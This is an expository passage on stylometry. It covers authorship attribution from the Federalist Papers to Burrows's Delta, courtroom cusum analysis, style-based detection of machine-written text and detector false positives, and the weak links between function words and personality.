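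Burstiness also has other meanings. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) defines it as the variance of perplexity from sentence to sentence, where perplexity measures how hard the text is for a language model to predict. *Distinguishing Chatbot from Human* (2024) uses it to mean that terms recur in clusters. Both papers associate high burstiness with human writing, but because they define it differently, evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other. *Feature-Augmented Transformers* avoids the confusion by listing word burstiness and sentence-length burstiness as separate features.

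### Hamilton or Madison?

Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published the 77 *Federalist* essays anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the United States Constitution. Historians agree on a single author for 62 of them. Three were joint work, and both Hamilton and Madison had a claim to the remaining twelve.

Sentence length did not distinguish Hamilton from Madison. In 1941, Frederick Mosteller and a colleague found means of 34.55 words for Hamilton and 34.59 for Madison, with similar average standard deviations of 19.2 and 20.3. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, turned to individual words after the historian Douglass Adair told them that "while" and "whilst" distinguished the two men quite well.

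In Mosteller and Wallace's study of the Federalist Papers, "upon" was the best single word for telling Hamilton from Madison. Hamilton used it about 3 times per 1,000 words and Madison about once per 6,000. By contrast, the rate of "war" varied widely within each man's work because it depended on whether an essay was about armies or elections.

To turn word counts into evidence, Mosteller and Wallace used Bayes' theorem:

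$$\text{final odds} = \text{initial odds} \times \frac{P(\text{count} \mid \text{Hamilton})}{P(\text{count} \mid \text{Madison})}$$

They illustrate the method with "also", using simplified rates of 0.25 per 1,000 words for Hamilton and 0.5 for Madison. Suppose a 2,000-word essay contains the word four times. If each man uses it at a steady rate, the probability of that count is 0.00158 for Hamilton and 0.0153 for Madison. Someone who began with even odds should now favour Madison by about 10 to 1. A historian who began at 999 to 1 for Hamilton should still favour him, but only by about 100 to 1. Repeating the calculation with another word multiplies the odds again, if the counts are independent.

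The main study used 30 words, chosen from 165 candidates. Mosteller and Wallace expected rare words such as "whilst" to distinguish writers well, and were surprised that the strongest group was eight very common words: "to", "this", "there", "on", "of", "by", "an" and "also".

The odds depended heavily on whether the calculation allowed a writer's habits to vary. The Poisson distribution assumes that a writer's rate for a word stays the same from essay to essay. The negative binomial distribution allows the rate to change, so an unusual count carries less weight. For one essay that Hamilton is known to have written, switching from the negative binomial to the Poisson raised the odds in his favour by a factor of about 22,000.

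Mosteller and Wallace concluded that Madison wrote all twelve disputed essays. After they reduced the odds to allow for their approximations, the two lowest in Madison's favor were 80 to 1 for No. 55 and 800 to 1 for No. 56. They distrusted the largest odds because the chance of a calculating error, or of Madison or Hamilton heavily revising the other's draft, is small but greater than one in a million.

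Even odds of 80 to 1 are less secure than they sound. Hoover (2018), in *Question on sample size*, reports that his tests almost always attribute No. 55 to Hamilton. The odds also consider only Hamilton or Madison as sole author, while some scholars still argue that the disputed essays were collaborations.

### Why function words work, and when they don't

Function words suit stylometry partly because they are common. A 2,000-word essay will contain many instances of "of" but may contain no "whilst". Still, a single function word can be scarce in a short text. If a writer uses a word 10 times per 1,000, it will appear about 5 times in 500 words, give or take 2, so the measured rate could easily be from 6 to 14 per 1,000. Many differences between writers are smaller than that.

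Function words also carry little information about a text's subject. *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026) explains that researchers who study topics or policy positions commonly discard them, while researchers who study authorship keep them because they reflect how a writer builds sentences and links clauses. But some function words depend on the subject or point of view. An essay about one man will be full of "his", and a first-person story will be full of "I". Mosteller and Wallace called pronouns and auxiliary verbs "dangerously contextual" and advised checking all other function words too. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) excludes pronouns and words that appear in too few of the texts.

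The usual third argument is that writers do not monitor these words. *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026) describes them as words that an author uses unconsciously. This is plausible for a writer working normally, but people do sometimes change them. In the edition that Mosteller and Wallace mainly used, *Federalist* No. 51 has two instances of "whilst", which their study counted as evidence for Madison. Hamilton had added one of them while preparing that edition. In No. 58, the book edition omits an "upon" that was in the newspaper. Putting it back cuts the odds for Madison by a factor of about 16, though they remain very high.

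A novelist may also write in an invented voice. *How does Burrows' Delta work on medieval Chinese poetic texts?* (2024) cites a 2023 article by Daniil Skorinkin and Boris Orekhov whose title states that imaginary writers can override an author's own signal.

### Burrows's Delta, step by step

Mosteller and Wallace spent years comparing two candidate authors. John Burrows, a literary scholar, wanted a method that could compare many candidates quickly. According to *Testing Burrows's 'Delta'*, he demonstrated it on 25 poets of the English Restoration, using the 150 most frequent words in the whole collection. The following example shows how the method works with three words and three authors, using invented rates per 1,000 words.

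| | the | and | but |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author A | 50 | 35 | 4 |
| Author B | 60 | 25 | 8 |
| Author C | 70 | 30 | 6 |
| Mean of the authors | 60 | 30 | 6 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Disputed text | 60 | 32 | 4 |

If an investigator simply adds up the differences in rate, the disputed text is 13 away from A, 11 from B and 14 from C. B looks closest, but mainly because its rate for "the" happens to match. "The" is so frequent that ordinary variation in it outweighs large relative differences in "but".

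Burrows therefore converted each rate into a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below the mean. For "but", the disputed text has a z-score of (4 − 6)/2, or −1. Delta is then the average absolute difference between two sets of z-scores:

$$\Delta(Q, A) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| z_i(Q) - z_i(A) \right|$$

| | z for the | z for and | z for but | Differences from disputed text | Delta |
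|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed text | 0 | 0.4 | −1 | | |
| Author A | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1.0, 0.6, 0.0 | 0.53 |
| Author B | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.0, 1.4, 2.0 | 1.13 |
| Author C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0, 0.4, 1.0 | 0.80 |

A now has the lowest Delta. Every word in the list has a similar chance of influencing the result, so the method relies on many weak clues instead of a few strong ones.

The ranking is easier to trust than any probability attached to it. *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* turns Delta into a probability by computing $e^{-c\Delta}$ for each candidate and dividing by the total, and it sets the constant $c$ to 20 to spread the values out. In the invented example, this gives author A a probability of 99.5%, but setting $c$ to 2 gives A only 53% from the same three Deltas. Unless a researcher has checked the constant against texts of known authorship, the percentage doesn't measure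 how often such an attribution is right.

One candidate will also have the lowest Delta even if none of the candidates wrote the text. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) distinguishes authorship attribution, which means finding the most likely author in a set, from authorship verification, which means deciding whether the same person wrote two documents. Verification needs a threshold for how close the documents must be, and the ranking alone does not provide one.

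Delta is also not strictly a measure of function words, because a list of the 500 most frequent words in a set of novels will include many nouns and verbs, and perhaps characters' names. Researchers have tried many other ways of measuring the distance between texts. Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, tested two new ones on literary texts in English, German, French and Russian, and one consistently matched or beat Burrows's original. They also break each distance down into the contributions of individual words, to show whether an attribution rests on function words such as "of" or on a character's name.

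### How much text, and of what kind?

The sample length needed to identify an author varies from text to text. Maciej Eder, who helped write a widely used program for computing Delta, first estimated that an attribution needs about 5,000 words. At 1,000 words, more than 60% of the attributions in his tests were wrong. *Short Samples in Authorship Attribution* lowers the estimate to less than 2,000 words, but only for texts with a clear authorial signal. Tests on some novels gave the wrong author however long the samples were, and an investigator can identify such a novel only when its author is already known.

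Hoover has had good results with texts of 500 words or fewer. These findings are compatible because text length is only one factor. In a survey of the field, Stamatatos (2009) lists the amount of known writing, the number of candidate authors and how evenly the known writing is spread among them. Choosing between two authors with distinctive habits is much easier than choosing among fifty similar ones.

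Eder found that words picked at random from throughout a book gave better results than a continuous passage of the same length. Random picking averages out the differences between scenes, but a real anonymous letter is a continuous passage, so tests on randomly picked words may overstate how well the method works in practice.

All this assumes that the known and disputed texts are of the same kind. Suppose the rates shown for author C in the invented table come from formal essays, but in letters C uses "the" 52 times per 1,000 words, "and" 34 times and "but" 6 times. A letter by C would then have a Delta of 0.47 from author A and 0.87 from C's own essays, so a correct application of the method would attribute it to the wrong person.

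Sandford, Aked and colleagues studied features such as the rate of short words and of words that begin with a vowel in *A critical examination of assumptions underlying the cusum technique of forensic linguistics*. In one experiment, students watched a short video and each described it once in speech and once in writing. The rates of nearly every feature differed significantly between the two descriptions. Across the study's materials, the rates varied as much within one person's language as between people.

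A side study by Mosteller and Wallace gives a rough measure of how much topic can weaken word counts as evidence of authorship. They chose and weighted words on about half of the essays of known authorship, then applied the same weights to the other half. The gap between the two authors shrank from 6.9 standard deviations to 4.5, though every essay still fell on the correct side. The gap for "upon" rose from 3.3 to 3.8, while the gap for common function words fell from 3.5 to 2.5. Two groups of more meaningful words, such as "language" and "destruction", lost a much larger share, falling from 2.7 to 0.9 and from 1.3 to 0.3.

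Not all of that loss comes from topic, since words chosen because they worked well on one set of texts tend to do worse on the next. The essays were all formal political prose, so the result supports the use of function words across political subjects but doesn't show that they would identify Hamilton as the author of his personal letters.

### Cusum analysis in the courts

A. Q. Morton made much stronger claims for his "cusum" method, which was used as evidence in British and Irish courts in the early 1990s. His earlier approach had attributed *Ulysses* to five authors. "Cusum" is short for cumulative sum, a running total that factories use to detect when a process starts to drift. Morton claimed that each person has habits, such as a fixed rate of two- and three-letter words, that stay the same in speech and writing, and that a change of habit within a text reveals a second author.

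An analyst counts the words in each sentence, subtracts the average, and keeps a running total of the differences. For sentences of 10, 20, 30 and 20 words, the average is 20 and the running total is −10, −10, 0, 0. The analyst then does the same for the "habit" words. If the same sentences contain 5, 10, 15 and 10 of these, the running total is −5, −5, 0, 0. The analyst stretches the second line to the scale of the first and lays one over the other. In this example, the lines match. A visible gap supposedly means that someone else wrote part of the text.

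Defence lawyers used these charts to argue that police officers had altered their clients' confessions. Holmes and Tweedie report that cusum evidence was vital in persuading appeal judges in London that Tommy McCrossen's conviction in one such case was wrong. It was also used in trials in Leicester and Dublin. Jill Farringdon's *Analysing for Authorship* (1996) presented cusum as an objective, scientific method. Michael Farringdon wrote in *stylometrics in the courts* (2001) that he, Morton and two others had testified in several countries.

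One weakness of the method is that longer sentences contain more short words whoever writes them, so the two lines tend to rise and fall together for any author. Holmes and Tweedie inserted five sentences by Jane Austen into a passage by the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein, and the chart showed no gap near the joins. A chart of the first hundred sentences of a Sherlock Holmes story, all by Conan Doyle, showed many gaps.

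Holmes and Tweedie also simulated a 25-sentence text in which the habit rate was halved for about five sentences. The change was easy to see when it came early, slight when it came around sentences 16 to 21, and almost impossible to see at the end. An analyst could therefore create or remove a gap by choosing where to start.

Holmes and Tweedie collected other researchers' measurements of how often the method was right. The psychologist David Canter analysed more than a hundred charts, using the correlation between the two lines instead of judging by eye. His test flagged 48% of single-author texts as mixed, but only 35% of the texts that were mixed. Canter also asked an assistant who was sympathetic to Morton's claims to judge the charts by eye, without knowing where they came from. The assistant judged between 62% and 68% of the charts in each set to be mixed, whether or not the texts were.

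Michael Hilton and David Holmes joined passages from different novels, or from different parts of the *Federalist*, and looked for the joins. Judging the overlaid lines by eye gave the correct answer in 5 of 18 tests on novels. The "weighted" cusum, which replaces the lines with a formal statistical test, was correct in 8 of those 18 and in 14 of 30 tests on the *Federalist*. Canter and Chester (*Investigation into the claim of weighted Cusum in authorship attribution studies*, 1997) tried the weighted version on 63 texts, 21 of which had more than one author. It flagged three texts, each of which had only one author.

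Sandford and colleagues explain why the method failed. They combined passages with similar and different habit rates, some by one author and some by two. The lines on the charts diverged when the habit rates differed, and a change of author made no significant difference. The charts did detect differences in habit rate, but one person's rate changes too often to be a sign of a second author.

None of this shows that the confessions were genuine. Police may well have altered some of them, but a cusum chart could not establish that they had. Morton's supporters had offered dozens of examples in which the method seemed to work, but they chose those examples themselves, so readers can't tell from them how often the method fails.

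Under the Daubert standard, US federal judges consider whether an expert's method has been tested and how often it is wrong. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) argues that text written partly by machines makes those questions harder to answer, and calls for validation that measures both error and bias across diverse populations.

### What a match shows

Function-word profiles have a much better record than cusum charts. A close match is good evidence that two texts share a source when there is enough text, the register is the same and the true author is among the candidates. That source may be a writer and an editor together, since editors also leave habits in a text, or a program such as a language model, which has recognisable habits too.

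A match does not reveal what the source is like. Mosteller and Wallace's calculation took no account of Hamilton's ambition or Madison's caution. "Upon" carried so much weight because Hamilton used it about 18 times as often as Madison, and it would have carried the same weight if their personalities had been reversed. Comparing the two men also can't show that frequent use of "upon" is a sign of ambition, because they differed in many other ways. Psychologists have found links between function words and personality across many writers, but these are far weaker than the differences in word use between Hamilton and Madison.

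## How well do style features identify machine-written text?

Stylometry is well suited to identifying machine-written text, because language models write in consistent ways and researchers can easily know which texts a model wrote. Shan and colleagues tested their one-line classifier, described in the first section, on about 5,000 human texts and 40,000 texts generated by eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. The texts came from Wikipedia, WikiHow, arXiv abstracts, and Reddit answers and stories.

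### Fourteen features, eight models

The 14 features cover vocabulary, text and sentence length, punctuation, the mix of vowels and consonants, sentence structure and readability. Shan and colleagues trained the classifier on 80% of a balanced sample and tested it on the other 20%, repeating this ten times. It was right 91.7% of the time on the pooled data and 92.6% to 95.8% within a single domain. Accuracy varied more between single models. It was at least 92.5% for seven of the eight, including 99.1% for Qwen 7B, but only 79.45% for GPT-OSS 120B, the larger of two open models from OpenAI.

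Shan and colleagues measured each feature's importance by shuffling its values among the training texts, retraining the classifier and recording how much accuracy fell. They did this for all the texts together, for each domain and for each model, making 14 conditions in total. Lexical diversity was among the five most important features in 13 conditions and entropy in 12. Other features mattered only in some conditions. The share of content words, for example, mattered in Reddit answers. Average sentence length hardly mattered in any condition. For GPT-OSS 120B, even shuffling lexical diversity did not reduce accuracy.

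"Lexical diversity" in this study is the plain TTR, which is higher in shorter texts, so one might suspect that the machine texts were simply shorter. The entropy result counts against that. Entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is word $i$'s share of the tokens, and it usually rises as a text grows. In the earlier example about the dog and the cat, the first sentence has a TTR of 0.80 and an entropy of 1.92 bits, while the whole text has a TTR of 0.67 and an entropy of 3.11 bits. Shorter machine texts would therefore have a higher TTR and a lower entropy. The machine texts in the study were higher on both. Shan and colleagues also sorted the texts into four bands by length and trained a separate classifier in each. Accuracy stayed between 90.2% and 95.3%, and TTR was the most important feature in every band. Lengths still vary within a band, but length is unlikely to explain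 most of the result.

It is less clear how well the classifier would do on a model it had never seen. When Shan and colleagues left a model out of the training data, they also left it out of the test, to see whether the same features stayed important. They also trained and tested classifiers on two commercial models, with accuracies of 82.1% for Gemini-3-Flash and 78.6% for GPT-5.4-mini. In another small follow-up, accuracy for Llama 8B was only 80.7%, against 97.8% in the main experiment at the same sampling temperature. They warn that this follow-up used a subset of prompts and isn't directly comparable, but they don't explain why the gap is so large. A smaller sample seems unlikely to explain it, since a classifier with 14 weights should not need many thousands of texts. The lower scores for the commercial models may have the same cause, so they don't necessarily show that those models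 write more like people.

### Why editing leaves a different trace

On these measures, text edited by a model stays close to its human source, as expected. A model chooses every word of an article it writes from scratch, but when it edits someone else's, it keeps the topic, the names, the order of the points and many whole phrases.

Shan and colleagues had three models edit 1,000 human documents according to 31 instructions, such as "Paraphrase this", and analysed 273,420 of the results. They compared their features with EditLens, a neural detector that takes the text itself as input. The table gives the AUC for each comparison.

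| Comparison | 14 style features | EditLens |
|---|---|---|
| Human or generated | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Edited or generated | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Human or edited | 0.80 | 0.97 |

With the threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of human texts, the style features caught 91% of generated texts but only 34% of edited ones. EditLens does better on edited text partly because its input includes individual words. For instance, "notably" was 27 times as common in edited text as in human text, and none of the 14 features counts it.

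Shan and colleagues also argue that editing leaves a distinct trace. Generated text has a higher TTR and higher entropy than human text, while edited text has a slightly higher TTR and lower entropy than its source. But shortening a text raises its TTR and lowers its entropy, and most of the instructions led the models to shorten. The next table gives their standardized differences between the edited texts and the originals, ordered by change in length.

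| Type of edit | Word count | Entropy | TTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concision | −0.70 | −0.61 | +0.80 |
| Clarity | −0.47 | −0.17 | +0.66 |
| Paraphrasing | −0.42 | −0.10 | +0.62 |
| Fluency | −0.41 | −0.08 | +0.64 |
| Structure | −0.38 | −0.06 | +0.49 |
| Tone | −0.27 | +0.12 | +0.49 |
| Grammar | +0.03 | +0.03 | −0.30 |
| Adding detail | +0.19 | +0.47 | +0.07 |

The more an edit shortened the text, the more entropy tended to fall and type-token ratio (TTR) to rise, so much of the change in these measures may be a by-product of cutting words. Length can't explain all of it, since edited arXiv abstracts became longer and still had a higher TTR. Shan and colleagues report length controls only for the comparison of human and generated text.

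Their other claim about editing is harder to accept. They say the main sign of editing is a sharp fall in lexical density, the share of content words, with a standardized difference of −3.10. Yet their own breakdown by type of edit shows lexical density rising in seven of the eight types and barely changing in the eighth. Averaging those figures cannot produce a large fall, so one of the calculations is probably wrong.

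The distinction between generated and edited text is also somewhat unclear, since the instruction in the sample prompt for the "generated" arXiv texts is to rephrase an existing abstract.

### Is machine text more or less varied?

Shan and colleagues' finding that machine text has a more varied vocabulary than human text contradicts most earlier work. The survey *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025) reports that studies "almost universally" found machine text much less diverse than human text. It cites seven studies that found this and two that found the opposite.

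Some older results depend on how researchers measured diversity. *ChatGPT as a commenter to the news* (2023) found that human comments were more diverse than comments by GPT-3.5. It used a corrected TTR, $V/\sqrt{2N}$, on the grounds that longer texts tend to have a higher TTR, when in fact they tend to have a lower one. The formula is root TTR divided by a constant, so it overcorrects for length and favours whichever side wrote more. The study also pooled the comments before measuring them. Many people wrote the human pool and one model wrote the machine pool, so the score reflects how much the commenters' vocabularies differ from each other as well as how varied each comment is.

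*Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (2023) also joined texts, to compute a standardized TTR averaged over equal segments. But it also computed MTLD, which gave the same order. Human news was the most diverse, followed closely by the LLaMa models, then Mistral, with Falcon far behind. *GenTREC* (2025), a set of machine-written documents for testing search engines, had an average MTLD of 60.0, against 77.5 for the human documents in an older test collection. The human scores were widely spread, so the difference is about 0.7 standard deviations.

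Other studies that allowed for text length found the opposite. In *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, texts by four ChatGPT models averaged 43.0 different words in a 50-word window, while texts by 240 people averaged 38.5, a difference of about 2.4 standard deviations. The machine texts were much longer, at 466 words against 273, which would have lowered a plain TTR. In *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive machine writing, model texts had a higher average MTLD than human texts in all 72 pairings of a model and a domain.

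| Study | Measure | Length control | Machine text is |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ChatGPT as a commenter to the news* | Corrected TTR of joined comments | Overcorrects | Less varied |
| *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* | Standardized TTR of joined texts; MTLD | Yes | Less varied |
| *GenTREC* | TTR, Maas, MTLD | Yes, with MTLD | Less varied |
| *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* | MATTR and five other measures | Yes, with MATTR | More varied |
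| Shan and colleagues | Plain TTR | Length bands | More varied |
| *SlopBench* | MTLD | Weak for very short texts | More varied |

Text length can distort such comparisons. Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Creative Choke Points for AI Generated Texts*, split news articles, emails and essays into introduction, body and conclusion, and compared human and machine versions on a large set of style features. The bodies looked the most alike, but when the researchers compared segments of equal length, the middle differed the most. *SlopBench* includes human messages as short as 20 tokens, far below the 100 that MTLD usually needs, and acknowledges that some of the gap may come from length. It treats email as the fairest comparison because the lengths are similar. For email, the human average MTLD was 101.5, and the models ranged from 107.3 to 149.8.

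Text length does not explain why studies report opposite signs, because studies that used MTLD or MATTR, which are less sensitive to length, also report both. Pooling explains only part of the older results.

The choice of human texts for comparison matters more. Average MTLD was about 66 for the human patients in PSI-Bench, 77.5 for the documents in *GenTREC*'s comparison and 101.5 for the emails in *SlopBench*. These figures are only roughly comparable because programs count words differently. Still, model text that scored 90 would have a more varied vocabulary than the first two sets of human texts and a less varied one than the third.

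The models have also changed. In the table, the three studies that found less variety date from 2023 and January 2025, and the three that found more are later. The study of ChatGPT models found that newer ones were less like people than older ones. General statements about machine text were already doubtful in 2023, when the news study found a larger gap between LLaMa and Falcon than between LLaMa and the human writers. Newer models are therefore the most likely main cause of the reversal, and differences in the human texts are the next most likely. This ranking is a judgement, because none of these papers tested old and new models against the same human texts with the same measure. One of the survey's two exceptions also dates from 2023, which doesn't fit a simple change over time.

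Machine-written text can have a narrower or wider vocabulary than human writing. A detector trained in 2023 to associate a narrow vocabulary with machine writing would be misled by the texts in Shan and colleagues' study, where the machine-written ones had the wider vocabulary.

### Telling one model from another

Models also differ from each other. Pawłowski and Walkowiak (2026), in *Stylometric Approach to AI-generated Texts*, took 744 passages from French-language fiction, had five models summarize each one, and asked the models to write a story from the summary in the original author's style. Their program labelled each text from the five texts that used the most frequent words at the most similar rates.

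Using the 100 most frequent words, the program separated human from machine texts with 96.9% accuracy. Always answering "machine" would have scored 81%, because most of the texts were machine-written. The program named the right source, out of five models and "human", 81.8% of the time, but it named the author a model was imitating only 29% of the time. With 5,000 words, accuracy fell to 42% for the source and rose to 86% for the imitated author. The longer list contains many content words, which come from the plot, so the program was probably recognizing the story as much as the style.

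Pawłowski and Walkowiak also found that each model's texts fell into two clusters. The split came from the prompting, not from plot, author or genre. Some stories had been too short, so the researchers had sent a second prompt asking for a longer version, and this changed the style. A model's "fingerprint" therefore depends partly on how someone uses the model.

Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a neural classifier to decide which of five chatbots had written a response. It was right 97.1% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. The classifier could use any wording or formatting, so this result shows that the models are distinguishable, but not which habits distinguish them. Reinhart and colleagues (2025) counted the kinds of grammatical and rhetorical features that linguists use to compare registers. They found differences among models and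 between models and people. The differences from people were larger for models trained to follow instructions.

Sentence length can also distinguish models. In *SenFlow*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed about 30% of the sentences from biomedical texts and news stories and had DeepSeek-V3.2 or Kimi K2 fill the gaps.

| Texts | Model | Mean words, human sentences | Mean words, machine sentences | Difference |
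|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 27.1 | 13.0 | −52% |
| Biomedical | Kimi K2 | 27.6 | 18.2 | −34% |
| News | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.4 | 12.5 | −46% |
| News | Kimi K2 | 23.6 | 16.0 | −32% |

All four detectors that Luo and colleagues trained on these texts identified DeepSeek's sentences more easily. This may be because those sentences were shorter, but the models also differ in other ways, and nobody repeated the test with sentences of equal length. Filling a gap is also an unusual task, and in Shan and colleagues' study, where the models wrote whole texts, average sentence length was one of the least useful features.

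### False accusations

A school that relies on a detector may punish a student for an essay the student actually wrote. In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native speakers for the TOEFL, an English proficiency exam. On average, the detectors labelled about 61% of these essays as machine-written, but they made few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. Many detectors at the time relied on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict, and writers with a limited vocabulary tend to produce predictable text.

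A classifier like Shan and colleagues' might make the opposite mistake. Because it treats a varied vocabulary as a sign of machine writing, it should tend to flag writers who use many different words more often than those who use few. That follows from its weights, but Shan and colleagues did not test the classifier on learners' essays.

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. They also had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each abstract, or write a new one from the article. The table shows the percentage of abstracts that each detector flagged.

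| Abstracts | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Originals, 2013–2015 | 0% | 0% |
| Originals, 2023–2025 | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Rewritten by the model, 2013–2015 | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| Rewritten by the model, 2023–2025 | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| Newly written from the article, 2023–2025 | 97.3% | 85.1% |

Only the originals from 2013–2015 certainly predate chatbots, and neither detector flagged any of those 306. With a sample of that size, the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 1%. The flags on recent originals may be false alarms, or their writers may have used a model.

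Karr and colleagues report that flags on recent abstracts were much more common in theology (26.6% with Pangram) than in chemistry (2.1%), and that detector scores rise with the share of long and academic words. They suggest that prose with many such words is more likely to be falsely flagged. But the detectors flagged none of the 152 older abstracts in political science and theology, so the ordinary style of those fields does not seem to be enough to trigger a flag. The correlation with long words was also calculated across originals and rewrites together, so it may only mean that the rewrites contain more long words.

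Pangram advertises that its detector is 99.98% accurate on machine-generated text, with almost no false positives, and GPTZero advertises a false-positive rate of 0.08%. Karr and colleagues say the flags on recent abstracts are inconsistent with such claims, but the results for older abstracts are consistent with them. Both companies also say their products now distinguish light editing from full generation. Karr and colleagues did not test this, because they applied a single cut-off to one score.

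If an institution uses a single cut-off, a student who wrote every argument and asked a model to improve the prose might well receive the same flag as one who had the model write everything. Whether flagging the first student is an error depends on the school's rules. The prompt in the study asked for prose that sounded "better and more human-like", which goes further than correcting grammar.

We cannot tell from these results whether detectors still treat non-native writers unfairly. Karr and colleagues did not study non-native writers as a separate group, and a good result on published abstracts is weak evidence of how a detector will perform on a learner's essay.

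Even a low error rate can produce many false accusations if few students cheat. Suppose 500 of 10,000 essays are machine-written. At the setting that wrongly flags 5% of human texts, a detector using Shan and colleagues' features would correctly flag about 457 essays and wrongly flag 475, so more than half of its flags would be false. At a setting that wrongly flags 1%, it would correctly flag about 400 and wrongly flag 95. A detector that really had a false-positive rate of 0.08% would wrongly flag about 8.

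Rewriting machine-written text weakens all of these signals, so a low score is poor evidence that a person wrote the text.

### What a correct label leaves open

Correctly identifying a sentence as machine-written does not establish whether it is true. One of the news stories in Luo and colleagues' collection concerns a driver who admitted causing a death, and one of the sentences that DeepSeek added reports that "the court heard details of the fatal collision". This is quite possibly true, but someone would have to check the court record to find out, as they would if a reporter had written it.

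Labelling a text as machine-written does not establish how good it is either. Mistral Large ranked in the middle of *SlopBench* for lexical diversity but opened its texts in the same few ways. *SlopBench* states in its discussion that the diversity result is not a claim about the quality of the writing.

Tabach asked each of his chatbot users for one piece in favour of remote work and another against it. Most pasted in the chatbot's text almost unchanged. A good detector could have correctly flagged nearly all of these pieces as machine-written, but this would not have shown which of the two positions each person believed.

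## Does writing style reveal personality?

Writing style carries some information about personality, but much less than readers tend to assume. Most of the research uses the Big Five model, which describes personality with five traits: openness (artistic, intellectual), conscientiousness (thorough, self-controlled), extraversion (outgoing, talkative), agreeableness (kind, trusting) and emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism, a tendency to be anxious and touchy). Researchers typically compare people's scores on a questionnaire about themselves with the words they use.

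### The case for small words

In a 1999 study, Pennebaker and Laura King analyzed essays by 1,203 psychology students who had also taken a personality questionnaire. According to *Secret Keepers* (Sourati, Ozcan and colleagues, 2024), students with higher neuroticism scores used more negative-emotion words. Pennebaker and King also examined diaries and the abstracts of psychology papers, and Schwartz and colleagues describe the results as quite consistent across these kinds of text. If the same habits appear in both a diary and a scientific abstract, they plausibly reflect the writer and not just the kind of text.

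Chung and Pennebaker also argue, as authorship researchers do, that small words such as articles and pronouns should be hard to fake because writers pay little attention to them.

The largest test of this idea used college grades instead of a personality questionnaire. Pennebaker, Chung and colleagues (2014), in *When Small Words Foretell Academic Success*, analysed two admissions essays from each of 25,975 students at a large state university. They combined eight kinds of function word into a categorical-dynamic index (CDI). Each term is a percentage of the essay's words:

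$$\begin{aligned} \text{CDI} = 30 &+ \text{articles} + \text{prepositions} - \text{personal pronouns} - \text{impersonal pronouns} \\ &- \text{auxiliary verbs} - \text{conjunctions} - \text{adverbs} - \text{negations} \end{aligned}$$

"The failure of the pump led to a redesign of the engine" would score high, while "I didn't know why it had failed, but I really wanted to fix it" would score low. Pennebaker and colleagues interpret this as a difference in thinking style, in which the first writer sorts the world into objects and concepts and the second tells a story about events.

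The index correlated with grades at 0.20 in the first year and 0.18 in the fourth. College entrance tests and high school class rank together explained 21.9% of the variance in first-year grades, and adding the index raised this to 23.0%. Using the eight categories separately added about two percentage points instead of one. The gains were small, but the correlation was positive in all eleven of the university's colleges, and many applicants probably had help with their essays.

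It is less clear that the index measures how students think. Applicants chose from a list of topics, so the index may partly measure whether a student decided to tell a story. Students with high scores also tended to have better test results and more educated parents. The index still improved prediction when the model included parental education, but practice in formal writing could produce both the style and the grades.

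### How stable are these habits?

The admissions study also allows a check on stability, because every student wrote two essays. The rate at which a student used a given kind of function word in one essay correlated with the rate in the other at only 0.28 on average. Averaging the two essays makes the measure steadier, and the Spearman-Brown formula estimates by how much. For $k$ texts whose scores correlate at $r$,

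$$\text{reliability} = \frac{k r}{1 + (k-1) r}$$

With two essays, this gives 0.44. Pennebaker and colleagues report 0.76, which the formula reaches only with eight.

In *Language of Perseverative Thoughts Predicts Emotion Regulation Strategy Choice*, Zhu, Trent and colleagues (2026) found even less stability in shorter texts. They asked college students to spend two minutes a night for ten nights writing down their negative thoughts about a recent experience. Differences between students accounted for only 13% to 27% of the variation in features such as the rate of "I" and of negative words. The rest was variation between nights, including the chance variation that any very short text produces.

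These results fit the claim that people have lasting word habits, if it refers to averages. If differences between people account for 20% of the variation in single diary entries, the average of ten entries has a reliability of about 0.71. A single entry is a poor predictor of the next one, so it is also weak evidence of a lasting trait.

### What 31 samples show

The best evidence on LIWC and the Big Five comes from *The kernel of truth in text-based personality assessment* (Koutsoumpis et al., 2022), which combined 31 samples with 85,724 people in total and examined 52 LIWC categories. Each self-reported trait's strongest correlation with a single category ranged from 0.08 for extraversion to 0.14 for agreeableness, ignoring the sign. All the categories together explained 5.1% of the variance in a trait, on average.

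Only some of the early findings held up. Emotionally stable people do use fewer negative-emotion words, with a correlation of −0.12. But Schwartz and colleagues describe Pennebaker and King as having found that agreeable people use more articles, and that correlation is −0.03 in Koutsoumpis and colleagues' supplement. Correlations also tended to be stronger in studies that used older versions of LIWC. The correlation between openness and words about the home, for instance, was −0.16 with the 2001 version, −0.07 with the 2007 version and −0.03 with the 2015 version. The word lists changed between versions, but early studies may also have overestimated some effects.

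The results particularly weaken the argument about function words. Function words alone explained only about 1.3% of the variance in self-reported traits, compared with 3.7% for content words. The comparison somewhat favors content words, because it included 37 content-word categories and nine function-word categories.

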